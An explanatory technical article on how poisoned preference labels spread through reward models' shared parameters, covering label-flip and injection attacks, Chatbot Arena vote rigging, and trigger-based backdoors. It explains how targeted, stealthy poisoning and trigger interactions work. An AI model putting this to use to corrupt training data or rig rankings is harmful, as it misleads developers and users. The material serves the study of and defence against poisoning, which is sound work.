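# How poisoned preference comparisons spread to unseen prompts through a reward model's shared parameters

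## Preference comparisons, reward models and ways to corrupt them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use many of these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any prompt and response a single score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In preference poisoning, someone deliberately corrupts the judgements to change the scores. A neural reward model computes every score with the same parameters, so a corrupted judgement about one prompt can change the scores of responses to unrelated prompts.

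Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a reward model on 15,000 comparisons after reversing 6.56% of the labels, always in favour of the longer response, to imitate annotators who mistake length for quality. On held-out pairs from other conversations, in which the shorter response was better, the model's accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on the original labels. They estimated which training comparisons did the most harm to this accuracy. One of the four most harmful was about the best place to surf in the continental United States. Its label favoured a longer response that offered a list of local professionals who might have good advice over one that recommended Rhode Island and northern California. The other three concerned rash guards, snacks between meals and Spanish phrases for a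 traveller. Three of the four labels had been reversed, and the fourth already favoured the longer response in the original data.

Min and colleagues illustrate a good short response by comparing a one-line "yes" to the question of whether Luxembourg belongs to the European Union with a padded version of the same answer. The corrupted model gets this kind of pair wrong more often, even though the question has nothing to do with surfing. If every response had its own separately fitted score, the surfing label could not have affected this pair.

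### From comparisons to scores

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label that marks one of them as preferred. The surfing pair comes from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, for which annotators read conversations between a person and an assistant and picked the better of two replies. Other datasets infer preferences indirectly. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) partly uses Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), whose compilers inferred 349,000 training preferences from up- and downvotes on Reddit. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators rate each response from 1 to 5 and the difference between the two responses' ratings is treated as a preference. When several people judge the same pair, developers usually keep only the majority's choice.

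A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This layer is called a scalar head, and developers usually read the score at the final token of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Min and colleagues built their reward model from Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and trained an add-on of about 42 million parameters instead of the whole network. The scores of a surfing response and a Luxembourg response both depend on these 42 million parameters.

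To train the model, developers need a rule that connects scores to labels. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

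The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Training adjusts the parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all comparisons, the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Suppose the short Luxembourg answer scores 1.2 and the padded one 0.4. The margin is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person prefers the short answer. If the label agrees, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If someone has reversed the label, the margin counts as −0.8 and the loss is about 1.17. The correct label pushes the margin up, and the slope of the loss has a magnitude of 0.31. The reversed label pushes the margin down, with a slope of magnitude 0.69. So when the model already orders a pair correctly, a wrong label has a stronger effect on the margin than the right label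 would. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss because it depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score has meaning only in relation to that of another response to the same prompt.

Developers use a trained reward model's scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the language model towards responses that scored well. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the developer shows the highest-scoring one to the user or uses it for further training. Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N selection for three rounds of training, with 32 responses per prompt. Both methods score new responses, which will hardly ever match a response in the reward model's training comparisons. A corrupted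 label therefore does most of its practical damage by changing the scores of responses that were not in the comparison it labels.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, but replaces the score with how much more probable the language model makes a response than a fixed reference model does. Some of the evidence on poisoning comes from models trained with DPO, because both methods train on the same comparisons, including any corrupted ones.

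### Label flips, injected comparisons and what the attacker wants

A label flip reverses which response a comparison marks as preferred, without changing the text. An injected comparison is a prompt, two responses and a label that the attacker adds to the training data. The poison rate is the share of training comparisons that the attacker flipped or injected.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that an attacker who flips labels is limited to the comparisons already in the dataset. An attacker who injects comparisons can instead write the pairs that best serve the attack. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model write replies that mention a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a chosen tone, and added comparisons in which those replies beat ordinary ones. They injected 2,000 comparisons into the part of HH-RLHF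 that they used (a poison rate they give as 4.6%) and 3,500 into SHP (1%).

Attacks also differ in aim. An indiscriminate attack is meant to make the reward model wrong as often as possible, the usual goal in older work on flipping the labels of classifiers. A targeted attack is meant to change the scores of particular responses. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang et al., 2024) studies two kinds of targeted label flips. Promotion raises responses the attacker selects above their competitors, and demotion lowers them. Examples include promoting harmful replies and demoting vaccine information when a user asks about an infectious disease. In the paper's experiment on the safety training of a language model, flipping 0.3% of the labels gave a success rate close to 100%.

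Random flips need far higher rates to do visible harm. Wenbin Wu (2026), a different researcher, flipped randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF for *Aligning to Illusions* and trained two reward models of different sizes at each poison rate. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be flipped before the average held-out margin fell by half. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because halving a margin and promoting a chosen response are different outcomes, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that which labels are flipped matters a great deal.

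Wu's own data support this, even though his flips had no target. When he flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly vanished in both models, and the smaller model ordered 40% of held-out pairs differently from its clean counterpart. When he flipped the 30% with the largest margins, it ordered only 23% differently. Min and colleagues' length flips are harder to classify, since they favour no particular response but all push in one direction.

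### Measuring spread

Spread is the change that poisoned comparisons cause in margins on prompts or responses that do not appear in them. Researchers measure it in three ways, which can give very different results for the same model.

The most direct way to measure the spread is to compare held-out margins before and after poisoning. Margins show small effects, even when the order of two responses doesn't change. But a drop in the average margin may reflect a general loss of confidence, because a model that spaces all its scores more closely has smaller margins even if it ranks every pair as before. Much of the drop in Wu's random-flip experiments looks like this general loss, since confident correct predictions became rarer and confident wrong ones did not become more common. Some of the change favored longer responses, though. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose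 from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped, although the flips had nothing to do with length.

Attack success on unseen inputs is the measure closest to what a targeted attacker cares about. The researcher takes prompts from outside the training set and counts how often the reward model scores the attacker's kind of response above an alternative. The third measure is clean accuracy, the share of uncorrupted held-out comparisons that the model orders correctly. Baumgärtner and colleagues report both for the same reward models, averaged over six entities and two tones:

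| Held-out test | HH-RLHF, clean training | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean training | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs in the right order (clean accuracy) | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Attacker's reply above the originally rejected one | 57.7% | 91.4% | 79.9% | 94.7% |
| Attacker's reply above the originally preferred one | 22.2% | 87.8% | 64.7% | 89.8% |

Poisoning hardly changed clean accuracy, but it did change how the model scored the attacker's replies. On HH-RLHF, the clean model usually scored such a reply below the one annotators had preferred, and the poisoned model usually scored it above. On SHP, the attack's success rate was 94.7%, but the clean model already scored the attacker's reply above the rejected one 79.9% of the time. Success rates on unseen inputs therefore measure spread only when compared with the clean model's rate.

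Clean accuracy has a second use, as a measure of stealth. Wu and colleagues count an attack as stealthy if accuracy on the test set does not fall much, and they argue that even a loss of more than 10% need not discredit a preference dataset, since people would put it down to disagreement among annotators. As a measure of spread it is weak, because gains and losses cancel. Min and colleagues' length experiment shows how. Accuracy fell from 58.5% to 49.9% on the held-out pairs where the shorter response deserved to win, but rose from 41.8% to 44.9% on the remaining pairs, where the longer one did. Weighted by the sizes of the two groups, overall accuracy went from about 49% to about 47%. (By that reckoning even the clean model did no better than a coin toss, so the drop on the concise pairs is better evidence than the level.)

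The cancelling affects anyone who uses the scores. In Wu's experiments, randomly flipping 10% of the comparisons lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 points, which no routine check would flag. He also had each corrupted model choose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and judged the choices with the clean model. The benefit of choosing among several responses shrank as the poison rate rose, and at 50% the chosen response was no better than a random one. The corrupted models' own scores for their choices kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

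### Why wrong labels are hard to spot

Unlike labels in an arithmetic dataset, preference labels cannot be checked by recalculating the answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned comparisons, because any one of them may come from an honest annotator with unusual tastes.

Honest annotators often disagree. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Even after leaving out cases where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs to find out why. Verbosity was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while outright errors in a response played a part in 14% and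 24%. If an attacker flips labels towards longer answers, the flipped labels will therefore resemble the most common kind of honest disagreement. The reward model's margins are little help in finding them, since standard Bradley–Terry training produces similar margins on contested pairs and on pairs where everyone agrees.

Ordinary labeling errors can also make poisoned comparisons harder to spot. Min and colleagues asked people to re-examine 100 randomly chosen comparisons from the HH-RLHF data before any tampering. The reviewers judged 13 of the labels wrong and called another 18 pairs a tie. The sample is small, so the error rate is rough, but it is about twice the share of labels that the researchers later reversed for their length experiment.

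Asking annotators to confirm their own choices may not help much either. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of responses. On four trials per person, Wu presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of cases, and many wrote reasons that fitted the response they had rejected.

Large accidental errors in preference data are eventually found. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Someone found the bug by reading through the data months after the release. At the 0.3% poisoning rate that was enough for Wu and colleagues' attack, someone reading just as patiently would see a flipped label only once in every few hundred comparisons and would have no particular reason to question it.

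## What a corrupted comparison changes when every response has its own score

A per-item estimator fits a free score θ to each response, and no two scores share any parameters. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, so annotators prefer response i to response j with probability σ(θᵢ − θⱼ). Minimising the same loss as before, which statisticians call maximum likelihood, gives one equation for each response:

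$$\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j) = w_i .$$

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of times annotators compared i with j, and wᵢ is the number of comparisons that i won. Each response's predicted wins must equal its actual wins.

Flipping one label can change the score of any response that a chain of comparisons links to the flipped pair. The flip changes the win counts of only the two responses in that pair, but the equation for each of them also contains the scores of every response that annotators compared it with, and the equations for those responses contain further scores. The flip cannot change scores outside this connected group, because no equation contains scores from both inside and outside it.

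### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose several annotators judge three responses to the same prompt. A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 6 of 10, and nobody compares A with C. The score margin for each compared pair reproduces that pair's results. The A–B margin is ln(7/3), or 0.85, and the B–C margin is ln(6/4), or 0.41. A therefore scores ln 3.5, or 1.25, higher than C.

Flipping one label means A beats B in only 6 of 10 comparisons. The A–B margin falls to ln(6/4), or 0.41. The A–C margin falls by the same amount, to 0.81, although the data contain no comparison of A with C. The B–C margin does not change.

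Next, add nine direct comparisons between A and C, of which A wins seven. Odds of 7 to 2 correspond to a margin of exactly ln 3.5, so these comparisons leave the original scores unchanged. They do change what the flip does:

| Margin | Before the flip | After the flip, no A–C comparisons | After the flip, nine A–C comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| B–C | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
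| A–C | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.07 |

The B–C margin has grown by 0.13, even though no label between B and C has changed. The direct A–C comparisons still imply a margin of 1.25, but the margins implied by the A–B and B–C comparisons now add up to only 0.81. No set of scores fits both, so the best fit spreads the disagreement over all three margins. Because of the extra comparisons, the flipped pair's margin falls by 0.31 instead of 0.44.

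A flip also has less effect when the same comparison is repeated many times. If A had beaten B in 70 of 100 comparisons, and no other chain of comparisons linked them, one flip would have reduced the margin by only 0.05.

### Why nothing crosses from one prompt to another

Annotators who label reward-model data normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's responses form a separate connected group. A per-item estimator gives each pair of prompt and response its own score, which means the same refusal given to two prompts counts as two items. With this estimator, flipping comparisons for one prompt has no effect on the scores for another, whatever the poison rate and however carefully the attacker chooses the flips.

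Many prompts have only one comparison, so the preferred response has a win rate of 1. The equation for the margin then has no finite solution, because σ reaches 1 only when the margin is infinite. A developer would have to penalize large scores to get a finite margin. Flipping the comparison would then reverse the sign of that margin and change nothing else.

Giving every response its own score keeps poisoned comparisons from affecting unseen prompts, but it also means that a response missing from the training data has no equation and therefore no score. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* that combining comparisons into a ranking has no separate test phase, unlike classification or regression. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection both need scores for new responses, so a per-item estimator can't be used for either.

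Some researchers have proposed comparing responses across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) includes a theoretical argument that this would improve label quality, because responses to different prompts should differ more in quality on average. Such comparisons would join prompts into larger groups. If only one comparison linked the surfing and Luxembourg prompts, flipping a surfing comparison would still not change the margin between the two Luxembourg responses, for the same reason that the B–C margin did not change in the first version of the example. The Luxembourg margin could change only if a loop of comparisons ran through both pairs.

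### Leaderboards that rank models by votes

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, uses per-item estimation on a large scale. Users of this public website send a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The items are the models, and each has one Bradley–Terry score. Each model is compared with many others across many prompts, so chains of votes connect the models, and a vote on one pair can affect the other models' scores.

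Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that flipped labels towards longer responses, tested this directly in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. They built a simulation from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and added new votes chosen to help a target model. In one version, the target rose five or six places even though it appeared in none of the new battles. Simulated attackers who voted for the target when it appeared and otherwise abstained gained nothing, as one would expect. Those who called every other battle a tie pushed the target down three places.

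Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, got larger movements on a smaller dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. They added up to 10,000 chosen votes, many of them on pairs that didn't include the target model. This raised some models by as much as 20 places, and every model below second place by at least one. They connect the weakness to the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate points for each rival a voter ranks below it. They cite earlier research showing that Bradley–Terry fitting implicitly aggregates preferences the same way. Under this rule, whether A finishes above B depends partly on how each does against C.

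The number of chosen votes needed for a given rise grew roughly in proportion to the dataset's size, which fits the dilution in the three-response example. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so by that estimate an attacker would need about fifty times as many chosen votes there.

Places are a crude measure of spread, though, because a small change in score moves a model many places when its rivals' scores are close to its own. Fleisig and colleagues found that the best predictor of how far strategic votes could raise a model in the ranking was the number of rivals with slightly higher scores.

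Scores at the top of the table can be just as close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting only two moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, so neither compared the top two directly. Such unexpected results affect the scores most. The researchers found the votes by estimating their influence, then confirmed the change of leader by refitting all the scores without them.

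Whether deleting votes changes the leader depends heavily on which votes are deleted. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the votes at random, nearly 300 times as many, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other leaderboards and sports datasets they tested, the same random deletion never changed the leader.

Deleting votes differs from poisoning them, and *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compared deletions with flips and additions on seven datasets. On a Chatbot Arena dataset of the same size, three flips or five deletions changed the leader. Huang and colleagues did it with two deletions, so five is evidently not always the minimum, although the two teams may have handled the data differently. Flips were more efficient on every dataset. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of 3,355 expert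 judgements on carefully designed questions, changing the leader took 46 flips or 92 deletions. A ratio of about two to one is unsurprising, because a flip removes a result and adds its opposite.

Changing the leader is much easier than scrambling the whole ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose thirty flips to disrupt the order as much as possible, and these reversed roughly 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, judging by the rank correlation they report. Thirty random flips barely changed the order. Removing the most influential model and all its votes (6.2% of the total) had a much broader effect, moving 28 of the remaining models by up to ten places. Across the datasets, the best predictor of a model's influence was how well connected it was to the others.

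Leaderboards also show what happens when prompts share a parameter. A model has one score for all prompts, so a vote on a Hungarian prompt counts towards its overall rank as much as a vote on an English one. Fleisig and colleagues added copies of existing votes on Hungarian prompts and raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. The copies didn't misrepresent anyone's preference, but they gave more weight to a language in which the model did well, and the resulting higher score applied to every other language too.

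### Attacks on HodgeRank and RankCentrality

Spread along chains also occurs in methods that do not use maximum likelihood. HodgeRank finds scores by least squares. It treats each win as evidence for a difference of 1 and minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\big(1-(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big)^2,$$

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j. Applied to the three responses above, without the A–C comparisons, it gives an A–B margin that falls by 0.20 after the flip, while the B–C margin stays the same. With the nine A–C comparisons, the A–B margin falls by 0.14 and the B–C margin rises by 0.06. The numbers are on a different scale from Bradley–Terry margins, but the pattern is the same.

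RankCentrality instead scores each item by the share of time a random walk spends there in the long run. At each step, the walk tends to move from an item to others that beat it. Beating an item that the walk visits often raises the winner's score more than beating one it seldom reaches, so every score also depends on comparisons between other items.

Ma and colleagues studied an attacker who wants a chosen item to rank first under either method and can change how many times each item beats each of the others. They prove that an attacker with complete information can make both methods return the desired ranking, and report successful attacks with incomplete information. Their analysis assumes a graph in which every item is linked directly to every other, which lets corruption spread about as easily as it could in any dataset.

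In a later paper, *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, the same group (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that attackers often cannot change results after the fact, such as a finished match or a cast ballot. They therefore consider an attacker who can only inject comparisons during data collection, without knowing which genuine comparisons will come next. They find that this attacker can still manipulate the rankings of both methods, in simulations and on real data.

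With either method, corrupting comparisons in one connected group of responses cannot change the margins within another. When no comparison links two groups, HodgeRank's least-squares problem splits into a separate problem for each, and RankCentrality's random walk has no path between them. For example, an attacker who can rewrite every comparison about surfing still cannot change the margin between two answers about Luxembourg.

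### Separate scores with a shared length term

Between per-item scores and a neural reward model lies a simple compromise, in which each item keeps its own score but all comparisons share a few additional coefficients. Chatbot Arena has a version of its leaderboard that corrects for response length. A standard way to do this is to write the probability that model i beats model j as

$$\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j+\beta z),$$

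where z is the difference in length between the two responses and β is a coefficient that the estimator fits to all the votes together. This coefficient can carry corruption where no chain of comparisons exists. Imagine two leaderboards with no models in common that share one value of β. Flips that favour longer answers on the first leaderboard raise β. On the second, length now accounts for more of the wins of models that write long answers, so their own scores fall.

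There is little direct evidence on this intermediate case. Min, Pang and colleagues repeated their attack on the length-corrected leaderboard, using 25 models and about 23,000 English votes. One strategy raised the model Vicuna-7B by 11 or 13 places, depending on the prompts, compared with nine on the ordinary leaderboard. The other three target models gained no more than before, and mostly less. Chains of votes also linked the models in this test, so the results do not separate the effect of the shared coefficient from that of the chains.

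On a leaderboard, β can capture an effect of length separate from a model's score because the same model writes answers of different lengths. A single response has a fixed length, so its free score can absorb any effect of that length. Adding a length coefficient to a fully flexible per-item estimator would therefore not spread the effect of the surfing flip to the Luxembourg pair. The coefficient can spread it only if the developer restricts the separate scores or, as in a neural reward model, removes them.

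## How shared parameters carry a corrupted comparison to other prompts

A linear reward model represents each prompt and response as a list of numbers φ(x, y), called features, and gives each feature one weight that applies to every prompt. The features might include how long a response is, whether it refuses the request or how friendly it sounds. The score is the weighted sum r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y). Unlike a per-item estimator, which learns a separate score for each response, this model can score a response that has never been compared with another. But any comparison that changes a weight also changes margins on other prompts.

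A comparison's margin equals w·z, where the difference vector z is the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. We can use these vectors in a short calculation of how much a flipped label changes any other margin. Under some conditions, the calculation also works for neural reward models.

### What one flip does to the gradient

Training adjusts the weights until the gradient of the summed loss is zero. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. A comparison with margin m contributes −σ(−m)z to it, and after a flip the same comparison contributes σ(m)z. Because σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1, the flip changes the gradient by

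$$\sigma(m)\,z-\big(-\sigma(-m)\,z\big)=z.$$

For the Luxembourg pair, which has a margin of 0.8, the correct label contributes −0.31z and the reversed label contributes 0.69z. For a pair with a margin of 4, the contributions are −0.02z and 0.98z. The two contributions differ by z in both cases, whatever the weights are.

Yang and colleagues prove this for DPO with log-linear policies, in which fixed features and a weight vector determine the probability of each response. The shift in that case is βz, where β is a constant in the DPO loss. They show that the same identity holds for a linear reward model. The shifts from several flips add up, so an attacker who knows the features can calculate the combined change in the gradient before training. Yang and colleagues use this to search for small sets of flips that produce a chosen result.

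Deleting a comparison changes the gradient by σ(−m)z. The change is half the effect of flipping the label when the model scores the two responses equally, 2% when it scores the preferred response higher by 4, and 98% when it scores that response lower by 4. This helps explain why the two votes whose deletion changed the leader of Chatbot Arena were both surprising losses to much weaker models. An injected comparison contributes −σ(−m)z to the gradient, so its effect shrinks as the model's scores come to match its label.

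### From the gradient to the margin of an unseen pair

Before the flip, the gradient at the trained weights is zero. After the flip of comparison i it is zᵢ, so the weights have to move until it is zero again. How far they move depends on how quickly the gradient changes with the weights. The matrix that records this is the Hessian,

$$H=\sum_j \sigma(m_j)\,\sigma(-m_j)\,z_j z_j^{\top},$$

plus a term λI if the developer penalises large weights. To first order the weights change by −H⁻¹zᵢ, and the margin of an unseen pair with difference vector zₜ changes by

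$$\Delta m_t \approx -\,z_t^{\top}H^{-1}z_i .$$

The vector zᵢ represents the flipped comparison's push on the weights. H⁻¹ converts this push into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where the other comparisons constrain the weights tightly and large where they do not. zₜ picks out the part of that change that affects the unseen pair. Because of the minus sign, a pair resembling the flipped one loses margin.

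This is a special case of the influence function that Min and colleagues applied to reward models. Their general formula estimates how much an output changes when one training example gets slightly more weight, and it uses the example's gradient where this one uses zᵢ. Its derivation assumes a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A linear reward model with a penalty on large weights satisfies this, but a neural reward model generally doesn't.

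The factor σ(mⱼ)σ(−mⱼ) is largest, at 1/4, when the model gives both responses in comparison j equal probability of being preferred. At a margin of 4 it is 0.018, so comparisons the model already predicts confidently do little to resist changes to the weights. Suppose 100 comparisons share the same difference vector and no others involve it. If the labels split 50 to 50, flipping one moves the margin by 0.04. If they split 98 to 2, flipping one of the 98 lowers the margin by 0.42, from 3.89 to 3.48. One flip therefore moves the margin ten times as far when annotators nearly all agree, but the margin stays well above zero, so the order of the responses doesn't change.

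For an example with two features, let the features be a response's length and the number of concrete examples it gives, and suppose

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad z_i=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}z_i=\begin{pmatrix}2/7\\-1/7\end{pmatrix}.$$

Before the flip, the preferred response in the comparison was one unit longer than the other and had the same number of examples. The flip lowers the weight on length by 0.286 and raises the weight on examples by 0.143.

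| Difference vector of the unseen pair | Overlap with the flipped comparison (zₜ·zᵢ) | Change in margin | Change with twice as much clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): longer | 1 | −0.286 | −0.143 |
| (0, 1): more examples | 0 | +0.143 | +0.071 |
| (1, 2): longer, with two more examples | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weight on examples rises because the off-diagonal entry of H is 1, which is positive, meaning that longer responses in the clean data also tend to give more examples. Lowering the weight on length makes the model's predictions for the clean comparisons worse, and raising the weight on examples partly compensates. The pair that differs only in examples therefore gains margin, even though the flipped comparison had nothing to do with examples. For the pair (1, 2), the two weight changes cancel exactly, so its margin stays the same. Similarity alone would not have predicted this, because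 the pair (1, 2) overlaps with the flipped comparison just as much as the pair (1, 0) does.

Doubling the clean data doubles H and halves every change, as long as the new comparisons are like the old ones and any penalty doubles too. Data of a different kind may not help. Suppose the developer instead adds comparisons whose responses differ only in examples, enough to raise the lower right entry of H from 2 to 4 without changing the trained weights. The pair (1, 0) still loses 0.267. The pair (1, 2), which the flip previously did not affect, now loses 0.133 because the weight on examples rises too little to compensate.

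### Which features reach other prompts

The per-item estimator is also a linear model, with one-hot features: each pair of prompt and response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Each difference vector then contains a 1, a −1 and zeros. The entry of H for two different responses is nonzero only if annotators compared them, so H splits into a separate block for each prompt, with zeros elsewhere. H has an inverse only after the developer fixes one score per prompt or penalises large scores, because adding a constant to every score in a block changes no margin. The inverse has the same blocks, so zₜᵀH⁻¹zᵢ is zero whenever the two comparisons concern different prompts.

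We can check the formula within a prompt against the exact results for responses A, B and C. Flipping one of ten A–B labels lowered the A–B margin by 0.44, and the formula gives a drop of 1/(10 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 0.48. With the nine A–C comparisons added, the formula gives changes of −0.33 for A–B and +0.13 for B–C, and the exact changes were −0.31 and +0.13.

When all prompts share the features, a feature that records only something about the prompt, such as whether it mentions surfing, has the same value for both responses. Its entry in the difference vector is zero, so its weight has no effect on any margin, and no label can change it. The same cancellation makes DPO possible. As Yang and colleagues recount, the score that DPO assigns to a response includes a term that depends only on the prompt and would be very hard to compute, but this term drops out when the loss subtracts one response's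 score from the other's.

Comparisons between responses to different prompts are an exception. The notation in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* allows each side of a comparison to have its own prompt. When the prompts differ, the difference vector keeps the features in which they differ, so a flip could change the weight on surfing. That weight's contribution still cancels between two answers about Luxembourg, but H can link the weight to others. For instance, if answers about surfing tend to be longer, the weight on length may change as well.

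Corrupted labels on ordinary comparisons affect other prompts whose responses differ in the same way, such as in length, refusal or tone. In the length experiment by Min and colleagues, the flipped comparisons covered many subjects, but every flip favoured the longer response. Their difference vectors therefore all push the weight on length in the same direction, while features specific to surfing or snacks appear in only a few of them. The changed length weight then also affects how the model compares two answers about Luxembourg that differ in length. In a second experiment, Min and colleagues flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter or agree with the user. Responses to almost any prompt can also differ in whether they agree with the user.

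### Why a trigger has to be an interaction

A trigger in the prompt is a prompt-only feature, so on its own it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. For an attack to change scores only when the trigger is present, the model needs a feature that combines the trigger with something about the response, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, a feature could equal 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and the response refuses, and 0 otherwise. The model can then weight refusals differently when the trigger is present.

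Suppose a dataset has 400 clean comparisons without the trigger and eight with it, each between a refusal and an answer, and annotators are evenly split in both groups. Each comparison adds 1/4 to H in its own direction. If refusal is the model's only feature, flipping one of the eight trigger comparisons from the refusal to the answer lowers the margin of refusals over answers by 1/102, or about 0.01, on all prompts. If the model also has a feature for the interaction between refusal and the trigger, the same flip lowers the margin by 0.5 on prompts with the trigger and doesn't change it on other prompts.

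The interaction makes the flip about fifty times as strong on the prompts the attacker targets, because only eight comparisons, instead of 408, constrain the relevant weight. It also removes the side effect on ordinary prompts that might have exposed the attack. With a penalty on large weights, ordinary prompts would change slightly, by about 0.003 if the penalty adds 1 to each diagonal entry of H. Without any clean comparisons that contain the trigger, only the penalty would constrain the interaction weight.

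### Neural reward models and the tangent kernel

A neural reward model has no fixed list of features, but for small changes in its parameters it behaves as if it did. Write θ for the parameters. The gradient of the score, ∇r(x, y), records how much the score changes when each parameter changes slightly. Replace the difference vector with a difference of gradients,

$$g=\nabla_\theta r(x,y_{\text{preferred}})-\nabla_\theta r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}).$$

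In the linear model, the gradient of the score is φ(x, y), so g equals z. Anything that adds the same amount to both responses' scores still cancels.

Yang and colleagues show that a flip shifts the training gradient of any differentiable reward model by exactly g, but g now depends on the parameters, so the shift changes as the model trains. They prove the corresponding result for DPO with neural policies and list three limitations: the attacker has to compute a separate gradient for every comparison, the calculation holds only near one setting of the parameters, and a gradient close to zero no longer guarantees that training will end near that setting. Their test on SHP avoided these difficulties by computing features with DistilBERT, a small language model whose parameters they kept fixed, so it does not show how well the method would work on a network whose parameters are all trained.

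If a single training step of size η uses the flipped label of comparison i instead of the correct one, the margin of an unseen pair t changes by an extra −η gₜ·gᵢ. The inner product gₜ·gᵢ, a value of the neural tangent kernel, is large when parameter changes that raise one margin also raise the other. For the surfing and Luxembourg pairs in Min and colleagues' model, each g would have about 42 million entries. H would have nearly two quadrillion, so estimating the effect of full retraining requires approximating H⁻¹.

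Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training a language model on one example changes its predictions for others. They split the effect of a training step into three factors. One measures how far the model's prediction is from the training label, another, the kernel, measures how strongly the two examples are connected, and the last converts the change in the network's raw outputs into a change in probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too many requests, uses the same formula to measure how much training on one prompt affects another. It measures this only for the first token of the response, because each later token also depends on the ones before it. A reward model gives one score to the whole response, so it avoids this complication.

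The kernel is easiest to interpret if the developer freezes the network and trains only the scalar head, a case Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyze in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* The features are then the network's last hidden representation, the list of numbers from which the head computes the score. Training on a comparison raises the score of any unseen response whose representation is more closely aligned with the preferred response's than with the rejected response's. Since these representations partly encode meaning, a comparison can affect responses that share no words with it.

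To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement, and tested the models on paraphrases of these responses. Reward models with a scalar head ordered every paraphrased pair correctly, on both training prompts and new ones. Models trained with DPO ordered the original responses perfectly but only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, so training them to prefer agreement had led them to prefer disagreement when the wording changed.

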